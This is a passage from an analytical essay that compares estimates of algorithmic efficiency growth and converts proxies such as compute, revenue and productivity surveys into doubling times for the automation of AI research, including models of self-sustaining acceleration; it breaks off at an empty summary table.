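Ho also led a 2024 paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3x a year. Cunningham and colleagues report the estimate from Whitfill and colleagues' paper on compute slowdowns as 3.5x, though Ho's post lists it as 3x. Ho's own best guess there is 10x, counting all the compute that goes into training. The post also cites Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, who tracked how the compute needed to reach many different capability levels fell over time. Scher's median estimate was 16x, and his overall guess was 20x.

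| Estimate | Method | Data | Growth per year | Doubling time (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | Statistical model, pretraining only | 2012–2023 | 3x | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model, mostly pretraining | to 2025 | 3.5x | 6.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Residual, mostly pretraining | to 2025 | 6x (1x to 50x) | 4.6 months |
| Ho's 2026 post | Judgement, all training | to early 2026 | 10x (2x to 50x) | 3.6 months |
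| Scher | Fixed capability, mostly pretraining | to 2025 | 16x | 3.0 months |

The five estimates in the table are not fully independent, since Ho led or wrote three of them and researchers have few models to study. The ranges are also very wide. Efficiency never doubles at 1x a year and doubles every 2.1 months at 50x.

For a milestone at the leading company, 6x a year is the most useful estimate because it is based on recent models, follows the frontier and comes from a calculation that others can check. The 3x and 10x estimates are reasonable limits, which put the doubling time between 3.6 and 7.6 months.

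### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems. The 2024 paper covers only pretraining. Newer estimates include some gains from post-training, but companies publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to measure a trend.

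Gains from post-training may be large. Ho's post cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved results on some mathematics and science tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. It also cites an informal figure from Anthropic of 3x a year for post-training, for which the company gave no reasoning. If pretraining and post-training each contributed 3x a year independently, efficiency would grow 9x a year, close to Ho's guess of 10x. But a single invention doesn't establish a trend, and its effect on the estimated growth rate depends on the period chosen. A tenfold gain multiplies annual growth by 10 if a forecaster looks at one year, but by only 2.2 if she spreads it over three.

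Scher's higher figure measures how quickly developers can match capabilities that others have already reached. One way is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Catch-up estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but it doesn't give the leading company a better model to learn from. Catch-up rates are therefore better evidence of how soon rivals will match today's best model than of how soon anyone will surpass it.

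Even without distilled models, the estimate depends on which models a forecaster follows. Ho and colleagues estimated 6x a year from the most capable models at each date, but 9x from the models with the best algorithms for their compute. The most capable model may lead because of a huge training run rather than the best algorithms.

The estimate also depends on the choice of test. The GPT-2 example measures how well a model predicts text, which leaves out most of what post-training adds. Benchmarks capture more of it, but developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally better at real work. Ho suspects that this slightly exaggerates progress.

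The statistical models also rest on doubtful assumptions. The 2024 paper, for example, assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also had the best algorithms, such a model cannot cleanly separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Ho reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper found. Growth nine times slower would lengthen a doubling time of 7.6 months to almost six years.

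### A product of research

Even if researchers settled these disagreements and found the exact growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, it would not be the growth rate of automation, because research improves efficiency whether people or AI systems do it. In the 2024 paper's data, efficiency tripled every year from 2012 to 2023, when people did nearly all the work.

A steady growth rate therefore measures the pace of research, and only a change in that rate could show that AI has sped it up. Suppose people working alone triple efficiency every year. If AI then doubles the pace of research, two years of progress fit into one, so efficiency grows 9x a year and its doubling time falls from 7.6 months to 3.8. The ratio of these two doubling times is the overall research speed-up, which is the evidence of automation, but neither is the doubling time of automation itself.

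To find out how fast automation is growing, a forecaster would have to measure that speed-up on at least two dates. If it was 1.25x a year ago and is 2x now, the part added by AI grew from 0.25 to 1, doubling every 6 months. None of the published estimates is precise enough for this. A speed-up of 1.59x, as in the earlier illustration based on Anthropic's surveys, would raise efficiency growth from 3x a year to 5.7x, and both growth rates are well inside the range Ho and colleagues give for the present rate.

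Ho's 2026 guess of 10x covers all training, while the 2024 estimate of 3x covers only pretraining. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that the pace of research has doubled, even though ln 10 is about 2.1 times ln 3. Ho thinks that progress may have sped up with the recent rise of post-training, but he is unsure how fast it was before.

A single method applied to the whole period gives better evidence of a change in pace. Ho and colleagues looked for a break in the growth of their capability score and found that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. AI was probably not the cause. Almost a year after the break, METR's trial found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. Ho and colleagues connect the faster progress with reasoning models, which people invented. A real change in the rate can therefore have causes other than automation.

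The same method can also report accelerations that didn't happen. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to investigate.

AI could be contributing even if efficiency grows at a steady rate, because researchers need more effort to keep up the same pace as they use up the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading companies' staff grew 2x to 3x a year from 2023 to 2025. If a company stopped hiring and AI did the work of the people it would have hired, efficiency might grow exactly as before. The return to research effort determines how much a given increase in effort should raise the growth rate.

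Testing whether AI can find improvements by itself avoids some of these problems. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that each 1% gain takes about $2,500 of human labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first gains cheaply but had more or less stopped improving by the time they had spent a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on one small model, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do inside a large company. But repeating the test with each new generation of agents would show whether AI's own contribution is growing, which can't be determined from the efficiency of finished models.

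### Uncertain compute figures

Estimating efficiency requires knowing how much compute developers used, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that the figures for models since 2024 are uncertain. These are the years in which AI could have begun to speed up research.

Errors in compute growth pass straight into the residual. In the worked example, capability rose as much as if developers had used 26 times the compute with unchanged algorithms. Efficiency growth is 26 divided by the actual growth in compute:

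| Assumed growth in compute per year | Efficiency growth per year (calculated) | Doubling time (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 10.6x | 3.5 months |
| 4x | 6.6x | 4.4 months |
| 5x | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
| 6x | 4.4x | 5.6 months |

As with revenue, an error of the same percentage in every figure doesn't change the estimated growth rate, but an error that grows over time does. If developers shift compute into post-training and outsiders count only pretraining, the outsiders will underestimate the growth in compute and attribute the difference to better algorithms.

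The product of the two growth rates is 26x in every row, so the split between them doesn't matter to a forecaster who only wants to know how fast effective compute is growing, provided she takes both rates from the same source. Combining compute growth of 5x from one study with efficiency growth of 10.6x from another gives 53x a year, twice the correct figure.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

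The calculations so far assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with old and new methods.

Gundlach and colleagues first removed improvements one at a time from a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from an older type of network called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. After adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total was still below 100x, compared with the 22,000x that the 2024 paper had found for 2012 to 2023.

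Measuring larger training runs closed much of the gap. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the target became harder, rising from 7.9x to 29x within the experiments. The trend implies a total gain of 3,360x when extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2023. The switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data together account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

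The doubling time of algorithmic efficiency therefore depends on the size of the training run. At the frontier, efficiency rose 3,360x over those years, or 2.1x a year, which is a doubling time of 11.2 months. For a very small run, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20x over a decade, a doubling time of 28 months (calculated). That is slower than computer chips improve under Moore's law.

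The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on which old algorithm a forecaster uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of modern transformer every year, with ever more compute. The transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows 63% a year, doubling every 17 months, but its advantage over a slightly simpler transformer stays at 2x. The developer has discovered nothing new, so the measured growth comes entirely from using more compute.

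If much of the historical growth in efficiency came from this source, efficiency is even weaker evidence about research than its dependence on human work already makes it, and it overlaps with the compute proxy. Slower compute growth would then do more harm, because developers would get less out of their existing algorithms as well as running fewer experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *A* and *T* both at 10, capability is 100. Doubling *A* alone leaves it at 100, because there is too little compute to exploit the better algorithms. Doubling *T* as well raises it to 400. In this case, AI researchers could make major discoveries that had no effect on capability until someone built more data centres.

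The evidence for scale-dependence is suggestive but limited. Ho points out that Gundlach and colleagues extended their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Better tuning might have improved the LSTMs, and the study leaves out post-training and everything invented after 2023. Ho also observes that models improved in the year before his post without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by gains from scale. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, people or AI systems might look for and find different algorithms.

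### Better data

Much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may be better training data. Ho's post compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. At 10x a year, efficiency should have grown about a million-fold in that time, but the two models' designs seem too similar to plausibly explain a gain that large. Meanwhile, developers have replaced raw internet text with carefully filtered text and with examples written by experts or other AI models. Ho, drawing on an argument by Beren Millidge, thinks better data accounts for most of the gain, though he is not certain that the numbers support this.

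Data complicates estimates of automation because companies can buy it. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and related costs. If a company doubles its data budget and its next model improves faster, measured efficiency growth rises even though AI does no more of the research.

Data written by AI models are a harder case. Producing them is research work that people used to do, so efficiency gained this way is partly a result of automation. But the models that write the data also use compute, which estimates of training compute usually leave out. Suppose a developer spends 50 units of compute generating examples and 50 units training on them, and the new model matches an older one that took 100 units to train. Efficiency has doubled if we count only the training compute, but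 it has not changed if we include the compute used to generate the examples.

### Training models and running them

All the estimates above concern the compute needed to train a model. An AI workforce also depends on the compute needed to run one, which can fall at a different rate. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that the efficiency of running models corresponds more directly to the number of AI researchers. A company that halves the compute each AI agent uses can run twice as many on the same chips. Halving the compute needed for training lets it train a better model, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a better model is worth.

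Chan, Winter and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could be wrong in either direction. A model trained with twice the effective compute might be only slightly better at research, or it might solve problems that no number of copies of the old model could solve.

The closest proxy for running efficiency is the price of using a model of a given capability. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a study that found prices falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the capability. If efficiency grew as fast as prices fell, it doubled every 3.8 months at the slowest rate and every 1.2 months at the fastest (calculated). But part of the fall came from cheaper hardware, which belongs to the compute proxy, and prices also drop when companies accept lower profit margins.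 Like Scher's estimate, these figures cover capabilities that developers have already reached, whereas a company automating its research usually wants its newest model, which may cost more to run than the last one.

The two kinds of efficiency also affect each other. Cunningham and colleagues model them as separate lines of research in which progress on one helps the other. A more capable model can find ways to run models with less compute, and the company can use the freed chips to run more AI researchers that work on making training more efficient. Developers can also trade one kind for the other. A model that reasons at length before answering may reach a given score with less training, but it uses more compute every time it runs. By the usual measure its developer has become more efficient, but the company can run fewer copies of the model on the same chips.

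## Turning a proxy's growth into growth of automation

An AI company's revenue could double every five months while the automation of its research doubles every three months, or every ten. To get from one to the other, a forecaster has to know how strongly automation responds when the proxy grows, which is an elasticity. The simplest assumption is that automation grows as a power of the proxy:

*X* = *k* × *P*^ε

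Here *X* is the measure of automation, *P* the proxy, *k* a constant and ε the elasticity. Each time *P* doubles, *X* grows by a factor of 2^ε, so

doubling time of *X* = doubling time of *P* / ε

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has been doubling every 4.8 months. If the elasticity of automation with respect to revenue is 0.5, automation doubles every 9.6 months, and if it is 2, every 2.4 months. A forecaster who uses the 4.8 months unchanged is implicitly assuming an elasticity of one.

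She can try to estimate the elasticity by comparing the two growth rates over the same period. Anthropic's quarterly revenue doubled every 3.0 months (calculated) between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, roughly the period of its staff surveys. If coding uplift − 1 doubled every 2.0 months, as the uncorrected surveys imply, the elasticity was 1.5. With the corrected doubling time of 3.5 months it was 0.9, and with Kokotajlo's figure of five months it was 0.6. The surveys are too uncertain to show whether the elasticity is above or below one.

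An elasticity estimated this way adds no information about the period it comes from, because applying it to the revenue figures gives back the survey result. It is useful later, when there are new revenue figures but no new survey. By then the elasticity may have changed, for instance because the company has started to sell advertising.

### From chips and algorithms to AI workers

Compute and algorithmic efficiency allow a more direct conversion, because together they determine how many AI workers a company can run. If compute grows 3.3x a year and efficiency 3x, the amount of AI labour grows 9.9x a year and doubles every 3.6 months (calculated). At a leading company's faster growth rates of 4x and 6x, it doubles every 2.6 months. Both results assume an elasticity of one, and that the compute needed to run a model falls as fast as the compute needed to train one.

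Twice as many workers rarely get twice as much research done. Redwood Research distinguishes serial acceleration, in which everyone at a company works *X* times faster, from parallel acceleration, in which the company has *X* times as many people of the same skill. For the same *X*, parallel acceleration speeds up research much less, because people have to divide up the work, wait for one another and combine their results.

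In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts milestones from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, a parallel uplift is worth the square root of that uplift in serial speed. Having a hundred times as many workers is therefore like having the same workers at ten times the speed. By this rule, growth in AI labour of 9.9x a year becomes 3.1x a year, and the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 7.3.

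The 7.3 months apply only once AI does nearly all the work, because the square root is taken of human and AI labour together. Suppose AI workers can do the same jobs as people, and the company has *a* times as much AI labour as human labour. The parallel uplift is 1 + *a* and the serial uplift *U* is the square root of that. While *a* is small, *U* − 1 is about *a*/2, so it doubles as fast as *a* does. In general, the elasticity of *U* − 1 to AI labour is (*U* + 1)/(2*U*), which falls from 1 towards 0.5 as uplift rises:

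| Serial uplift | Elasticity of uplift − 1 to AI labour | Doubling time of uplift − 1 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 0.90 | 4.0 months |
| 2x | 0.75 | 4.8 months |
| 4x | 0.63 | 5.8 months |
| 20x | 0.53 | 6.9 months |

The table holds the human workforce constant. If a company's staff doubles or triples every year, as it did at the leading companies from 2023 to 2025, AI labour per person grows only 3.3x to 5x a year. It then doubles every 5.2 to 7.0 months even before taking the square root.

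There is also no reason for the exponent to stay at one half. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the effort available or the means of dividing, coordinating and combining it. Anthropic's teams of AI agents are an example of such means, because they let one project use more compute productively. When coordination is scarcer, another thousand agents add nothing and the elasticity is zero. If someone then finds a better way to organise agents, many that were idle or duplicating each other's work become useful at once.

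### From index points to uplift

Cunningham and colleagues look at how much more productive people became as models improved, rather than counting workers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown any uplift in productivity. If uplift was 1x then and has since reached the 4x of Anthropic's April survey, it grew about 9% per point (4^(1/16)) and doubled every 8 points. At 15 points a year, 8 points take 6.4 months (calculated).

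The elasticity rule gives the same answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that 1% more effective compute adds about 0.065 points to the index, so a tenfold increase adds 15 points. At 9% a point, those 15 points raise uplift 3.7-fold, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.56. Effective compute that grows tenfold a year doubles every 3.6 months, so uplift doubles every 6.4 months (3.6 divided by 0.56). The elasticity is close to the 0.5 implied by the square root, but the two figures come from unrelated assumptions, so their agreement may be a coincidence.

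The calculation mixes two models, since the 4x is for Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview were 20 points above 3.7 Sonnet, the gain would be 7% a point and uplift would double every 8 months. An error in the 4x would change the result more. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate, and Todd, agreeing with Greenblatt, puts the true gain in labour productivity at around 1.6x. With 1.6x over 16 points, the gain would be 3% a point and uplift would double every 19 months (calculated).

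These are doubling times for uplift. Uplift − 1 has no doubling time over the whole period because it starts at zero. If uplift keeps growing 9% per point, the doubling time of uplift − 1 at a given moment is 3.2 months when uplift is 2x, 4.8 months at 4x and 6.1 months at 20x. Extending the 9% growth therefore gives a different forecast from extending an exponential in uplift − 1, even if both start from the same estimate for today.

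### From faster researchers to faster research

Faster researchers still have to share the same chips. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's survey, assumes that

pace of AI R&D = (serial uplift)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so research goes twice as fast if people work twice as fast and have twice the compute. If only the people speed up, research speeds up by less than they do. Kwa applies the formula to his estimate that Anthropic's researchers work 2.83 times as fast, which he derived from the amount of code they merge. With no extra compute, AI R&D goes 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast.

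Kwa treats the 1.77x as the overall speed-up of R&D, but Greenblatt applies it only to the share of AI progress that comes from better algorithms, which he puts at about two thirds. He attributes the other third to larger training runs, whose size doesn't increase when researchers work faster. The overall research speed-up is then 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or 1.51x.

Greenblatt is unsure about the exponents and regards 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible for labour. The choice makes a large difference:

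| Exponent on labour | AI R&D speed-up at 2.83x uplift (calculated) | Overall research speed-up (calculated) | Uplift needed to double overall progress (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37x | 1.24x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.77x | 1.51x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.07x | 1.71x | 3.7x |

Forecasters disagree about the last column by almost as much. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures model to require a serial uplift of around 8x for AI progress to double. Anthropic estimated that the required uplift is roughly ten times what it observes, or about 40x if it meant the 4x from its survey. Greenblatt is very sceptical and thinks 40x would do much more than double the pace. If overall progress were a simple power of uplift, the exponent would be 0.42 for Greenblatt's own figure, 0.33 for 8x and 0.19 for 40x.

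An exponent of 0.55 means that the speed-up takes almost twice as long to double as uplift does, but this is not true of the part that AI adds, which is the speed-up minus 1. According to the figures for merged code, researchers' uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.58x to 2.83x between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Greenblatt's formula converts this into an AI R&D speed-up that rose from 1.29x to 1.77x. The speed-up was doubling every 13.0 months, but the speed-up minus 1 rose from 0.29 to 0.77 and was doubling every 4.2 months (both calculated). That is only slightly slower than the 3.6 months for uplift minus 1.

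Compute also speeds up research, whether or not AI does any of the work. Kwa points out that tripling compute every year raises research effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.6x a year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5x, AI R&D would go 5.1 times as fast, but AI labour would account for only a factor of two. To infer automation from the pace of research, one first has to remove the contribution of compute. Greenblatt's formula is meant for increases of less than about 30-fold, so it can't be extended to a company with thousands of times today's labour.

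### Automation as a function of effective compute

A share of work cannot grow as a power of anything for long, because it stops at 100%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa wrote in February 2026, deals with this by making the share a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures model but cut the number of parameters from 33 to 8. The automation equation can be written as

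*f*/(1 − *f*) = (*CS*/*E*)^*v*

where *f* is the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can automate, *C* is compute, *S* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks. The left-hand side is the odds. A logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute therefore means that the odds are a power of effective compute, with *v* as the elasticity. Kwa also assumes that automated tasks take no human time, so the odds equal uplift − 1, and the elasticity rule applies to uplift − 1 exactly.

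Kwa puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2, so effective compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise the share from 50% to 73%. In his model, effective compute initially grows 13x a year, or doubles every 3.2 months. At that rate, uplift − 1 for research as a whole doubles every 4.9 to 13.6 months (calculated).

The other equation determines how quickly algorithms improve:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

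*L* is the number of human researchers. They work only on tasks that AI can't do, so when AI has taken over 99% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. The exponent α limits how much this extra labour speeds up research. If α is 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, 100 times the labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast. The exponent ζ measures how much compute helps, and β measures how much harder it gets to find further improvements.

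| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Share automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% (uplift of 1.33x to 2x) |
| Efficiency growth in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's part of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute | grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then slows from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

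Kwa ran the model on random draws of the uncertain inputs. The median date for 99% automation is late 2032, though the note also gives mid-2032. In a rough check by hand, using the middle of his ranges for *f* and *v*, the odds have to rise from 0.6 to 99. That is 7.4 doublings, which at 9.2 months each would take until September 2031. The simulated date is about a year later, presumably because diminishing returns and slower compute growth after 2029 outweigh the help from automated research.

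The date depends most on β and *v*. Even with β at 0.9, the median is 2034. A slow *v* alone moves it into 2036 only if 1/*v* is above 3.6. Labour's part of the returns makes little difference, because labour and compute both grow quickly. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, calls its inputs educated guesses and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He sees little chance of testing the model on earlier years, because AI automated hardly any research then.

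Kwa made several assumptions that should delay automation. For example, AI never automates 100% of the tasks, and extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others. He also made one that should bring it forward, that labour and compute combine as in a Cobb–Douglas function. Kwa reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project rejected this form because infinite compute would then give infinite progress even with a fixed amount of labour. Kwa doesn't find that so implausible, and adds that the ratio of labour to compute changes by only 10 to 100 times over the period, too little for the choice to matter much. The choice matters more in the AI Futures model, because AI can eventually automate all coding and the amount of coding labour is then no longer tied to the number of people.

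Kwa wanted to measure uplift instead of time horizons, because changing one parameter in the AI Futures model, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. One of that model's authors doubted that uplift would narrow the range much, and thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation arriving before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than his model's results implied.

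Kwa still thought that current uplift was evidence against the latest dates. If uplift was 1.6x at the start of 2026, AI was doing 37.5% of the work. If AI was doing at most 20% a year earlier, the odds (AI's share divided by the human share) rose at least 2.4-fold in a year, doubling every 9.5 months or faster. The AI Futures author replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or about whether automation follows a logistic curve. He also corrected the 1.6x, which Kwa had taken from the AI Futures website, to 1.8x. With that correction, the odds doubled every 7.2 months or faster (calculated).

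They agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better guide by the end of 2026, and in August the AI Futures Project called coding uplift its favourite method. The readings published since February suggest a steeper curve than Kwa assumed. With effective compute doubling every 3.2 months, Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for coding uplift − 1 corresponds to a 1/*v* of about 1.5, at the edge of Kwa's range. The 3.6-month doubling time from merged code corresponds to 1.1, outside that range. Either automation responds more strongly to better models than Kwa expected, or these readings overstate how fast uplift is growing.

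### When automation sustains its own growth

In all these conversions, a constant doubling time for the proxy gives a roughly constant doubling time for automation. This would be wrong if automated research made algorithms improve faster and faster. Cunningham and colleagues work out when that would happen.

Let *R* be research effort, which combines people, AI workers and experiments. Efficiency *A* improves as in the model of compute slowdowns by Whitfill and colleagues, with *R* in place of experimental compute:

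growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*^λ / *A*^β

As in that model, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast as its input. This ratio is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both rates to be 3x a year, which gives a return of 1.

Now suppose that staff and chips stay fixed and only AI improves. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by *a*%, and 1% more capability raises research effort by *b*%, then *R* is proportional to *A*^(*ab*). Substituting this gives

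growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ*ab* − β)

The growth rate rises with *A* only if the exponent is positive, which means that

(λ/β) × *a* × *b* > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, because progress speeds up without any more people or chips. They measure capability as *e* raised to the Epoch Capabilities Index score, so 1% more capability is 0.01 points. On this scale *a* is 6.5, so with a return to research of 1, *b* must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each point on the index must therefore raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to it had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

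The surveys' figure of 9% a point is below this threshold and gives a product of 0.56 instead of 1. The 9% is probably too high, because the surveys measured people's productivity, while research effort also includes compute. If a 4x uplift multiplies research effort by only Greenblatt's factor of 4^0.55, the gain is about 5% a point and the product is 0.31 (calculated).

The threshold itself is much less certain than a single figure suggests. Other published growth rates for algorithmic efficiency would lower it, and faster growth in research effort would raise it:

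| Efficiency growth per year | Research effort growth per year | Return to research | Threshold per index point (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6x | 3x | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10x | 3x | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3x | 5x | 0.7 | 23% |

With Ho's guess of 10x for efficiency, a gain of 9% a point would be above the threshold, which would reverse the conclusion. The last row is also possible. Cunningham and colleagues left the compute that runs AI researchers out of their growth rate for research effort, but OpenAI's figures show that this compute has recently grown very fast.

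Other kinds of software give some idea of the return to research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* has its best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure the gain from every change. The paper converted those gains into equivalent computing time and measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran. The estimated return was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 is quite possible. At 0.83, the threshold would be 19% a point.

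Epoch AI's median estimates of the return to research were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, but each came from a single growth rate, and none was significantly different from 1. Earlier research found a return of about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole. Returns to research seem unusually high in software, though Epoch AI cautions that this may be partly because hardware was improving at the same time.

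Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate *b* without asking anyone about productivity. If a company spends its money efficiently, *b* is the share of its research budget that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. A study of the trade-off between training and running models implies that this factor is between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold of 0.15, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15 (both calculated). The study dates from 2023 and nobody has published the actual share, so these figures are a reason to doubt that companies are near the threshold, but not an estimate of how far away they are.

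### Doubling times below the threshold

If the product is below 1 and a company stops adding staff and chips, its doubling times lengthen. With the product of 0.56, and assuming λ and β are both 1, a 6-month doubling of efficiency is followed by one that takes 8 months and then one that takes 11 (calculated). AI still helps with the research, but the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

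In practice staff and chips keep growing, so a constant doubling time is possible below the threshold. If inputs from outside the loop grow at a steady rate and the product stays at *p*, the growth rate of efficiency settles at 1/(1 − *p*) times what it would be without the loop. Suppose that efficiency would double every 7.6 months without AI's help:

| Product of the elasticities (*p*) | Growth multiplied by | Doubling time of efficiency (calculated) |
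|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.6 months |
| 0.31 | 1.4 | 5.2 months |
| 0.56 | 2.3 | 3.3 months |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.5 months |

The doubling time still depends on the growth of staff and chips. If that growth rate halves, the doubling time eventually becomes twice as long in every row of the table. The table also shows that progress can become much faster without reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If *p* rose from 0.56 to 0.8, the doubling time would fall by more than half, and a forecast that assumed a constant doubling time would be badly wrong.

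Cunningham and colleagues expect *b* to be rising, and *p* with it. They observe that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% is an average since early 2025, so the latest value could be higher. Anthropic's code figures are too erratic to show whether it is. If the index rose steadily by 15 points a year, researchers' uplift grew by 12% per index point from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, and by 4% per point over the following quarter (both calculated). The 12% is probably too high, since the newest model in that quarter was above the long-run trend.

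An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system whose computing cost is the sum of the costs of two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part accounts for half the cost and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole system becomes 1.8 times as efficient. The total gain cannot exceed 2x, however much further AI improves that part. Elasticities measured during such a spurt would look high, and a forecaster who extrapolated from them would greatly overestimate future growth.

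The calculation also leaves out the revenue and investment that better AI brings in, which pay for more chips and so improve AI again. Including this loop makes a self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach. Cunningham and colleagues omit it partly because it works more slowly. They describe their result as very rough and say they have almost no evidence on how much research effort responds to capability, the quantity they compare with the 15%.

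After METR published a report from inside Anthropic in November 2026, many people reconsidered how soon AI might automate its own research, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The blogger thinks AI that can fully automate AI research has a somewhat less than even chance of arriving in 2027. The AI Futures Project titled its 10 November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

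## Setting a range and a central estimate

A forecaster now has more than a dozen doubling times, ranging from under a month to over a year. They describe different quantities, so averaging them would make no sense. She should first write down what doubles in each case, then convert as many as she can to a single quantity, which for the Automated Coder is uplift − 1.

Two measurements from late 2026 belong on her list. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning AI models. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, so speed on this task doubled every 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift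 of 2x, Fable 5 gave 3.6x, and uplift − 1 doubled every 2.9 months. Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so it avoided the reluctance that spoiled METR's earlier trial. But it covered only one task, whose result is unusually easy to measure.

The other measurement is OpenAI's estimate of how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success therefore doubled every 4.6 months on the shorter tasks and every 3.8 months on the longer ones. If AI's share of all research work has grown like its share of these tasks, uplift − 1 has doubled at the same rates. This assumption is generous, because success varies by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code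 that serves models to users.

The table converts each estimate to uplift − 1 where possible. Conversions that depend on the current level of uplift assume 2x.

| Evidence | What doubles | Doubling time | Converted to uplift − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
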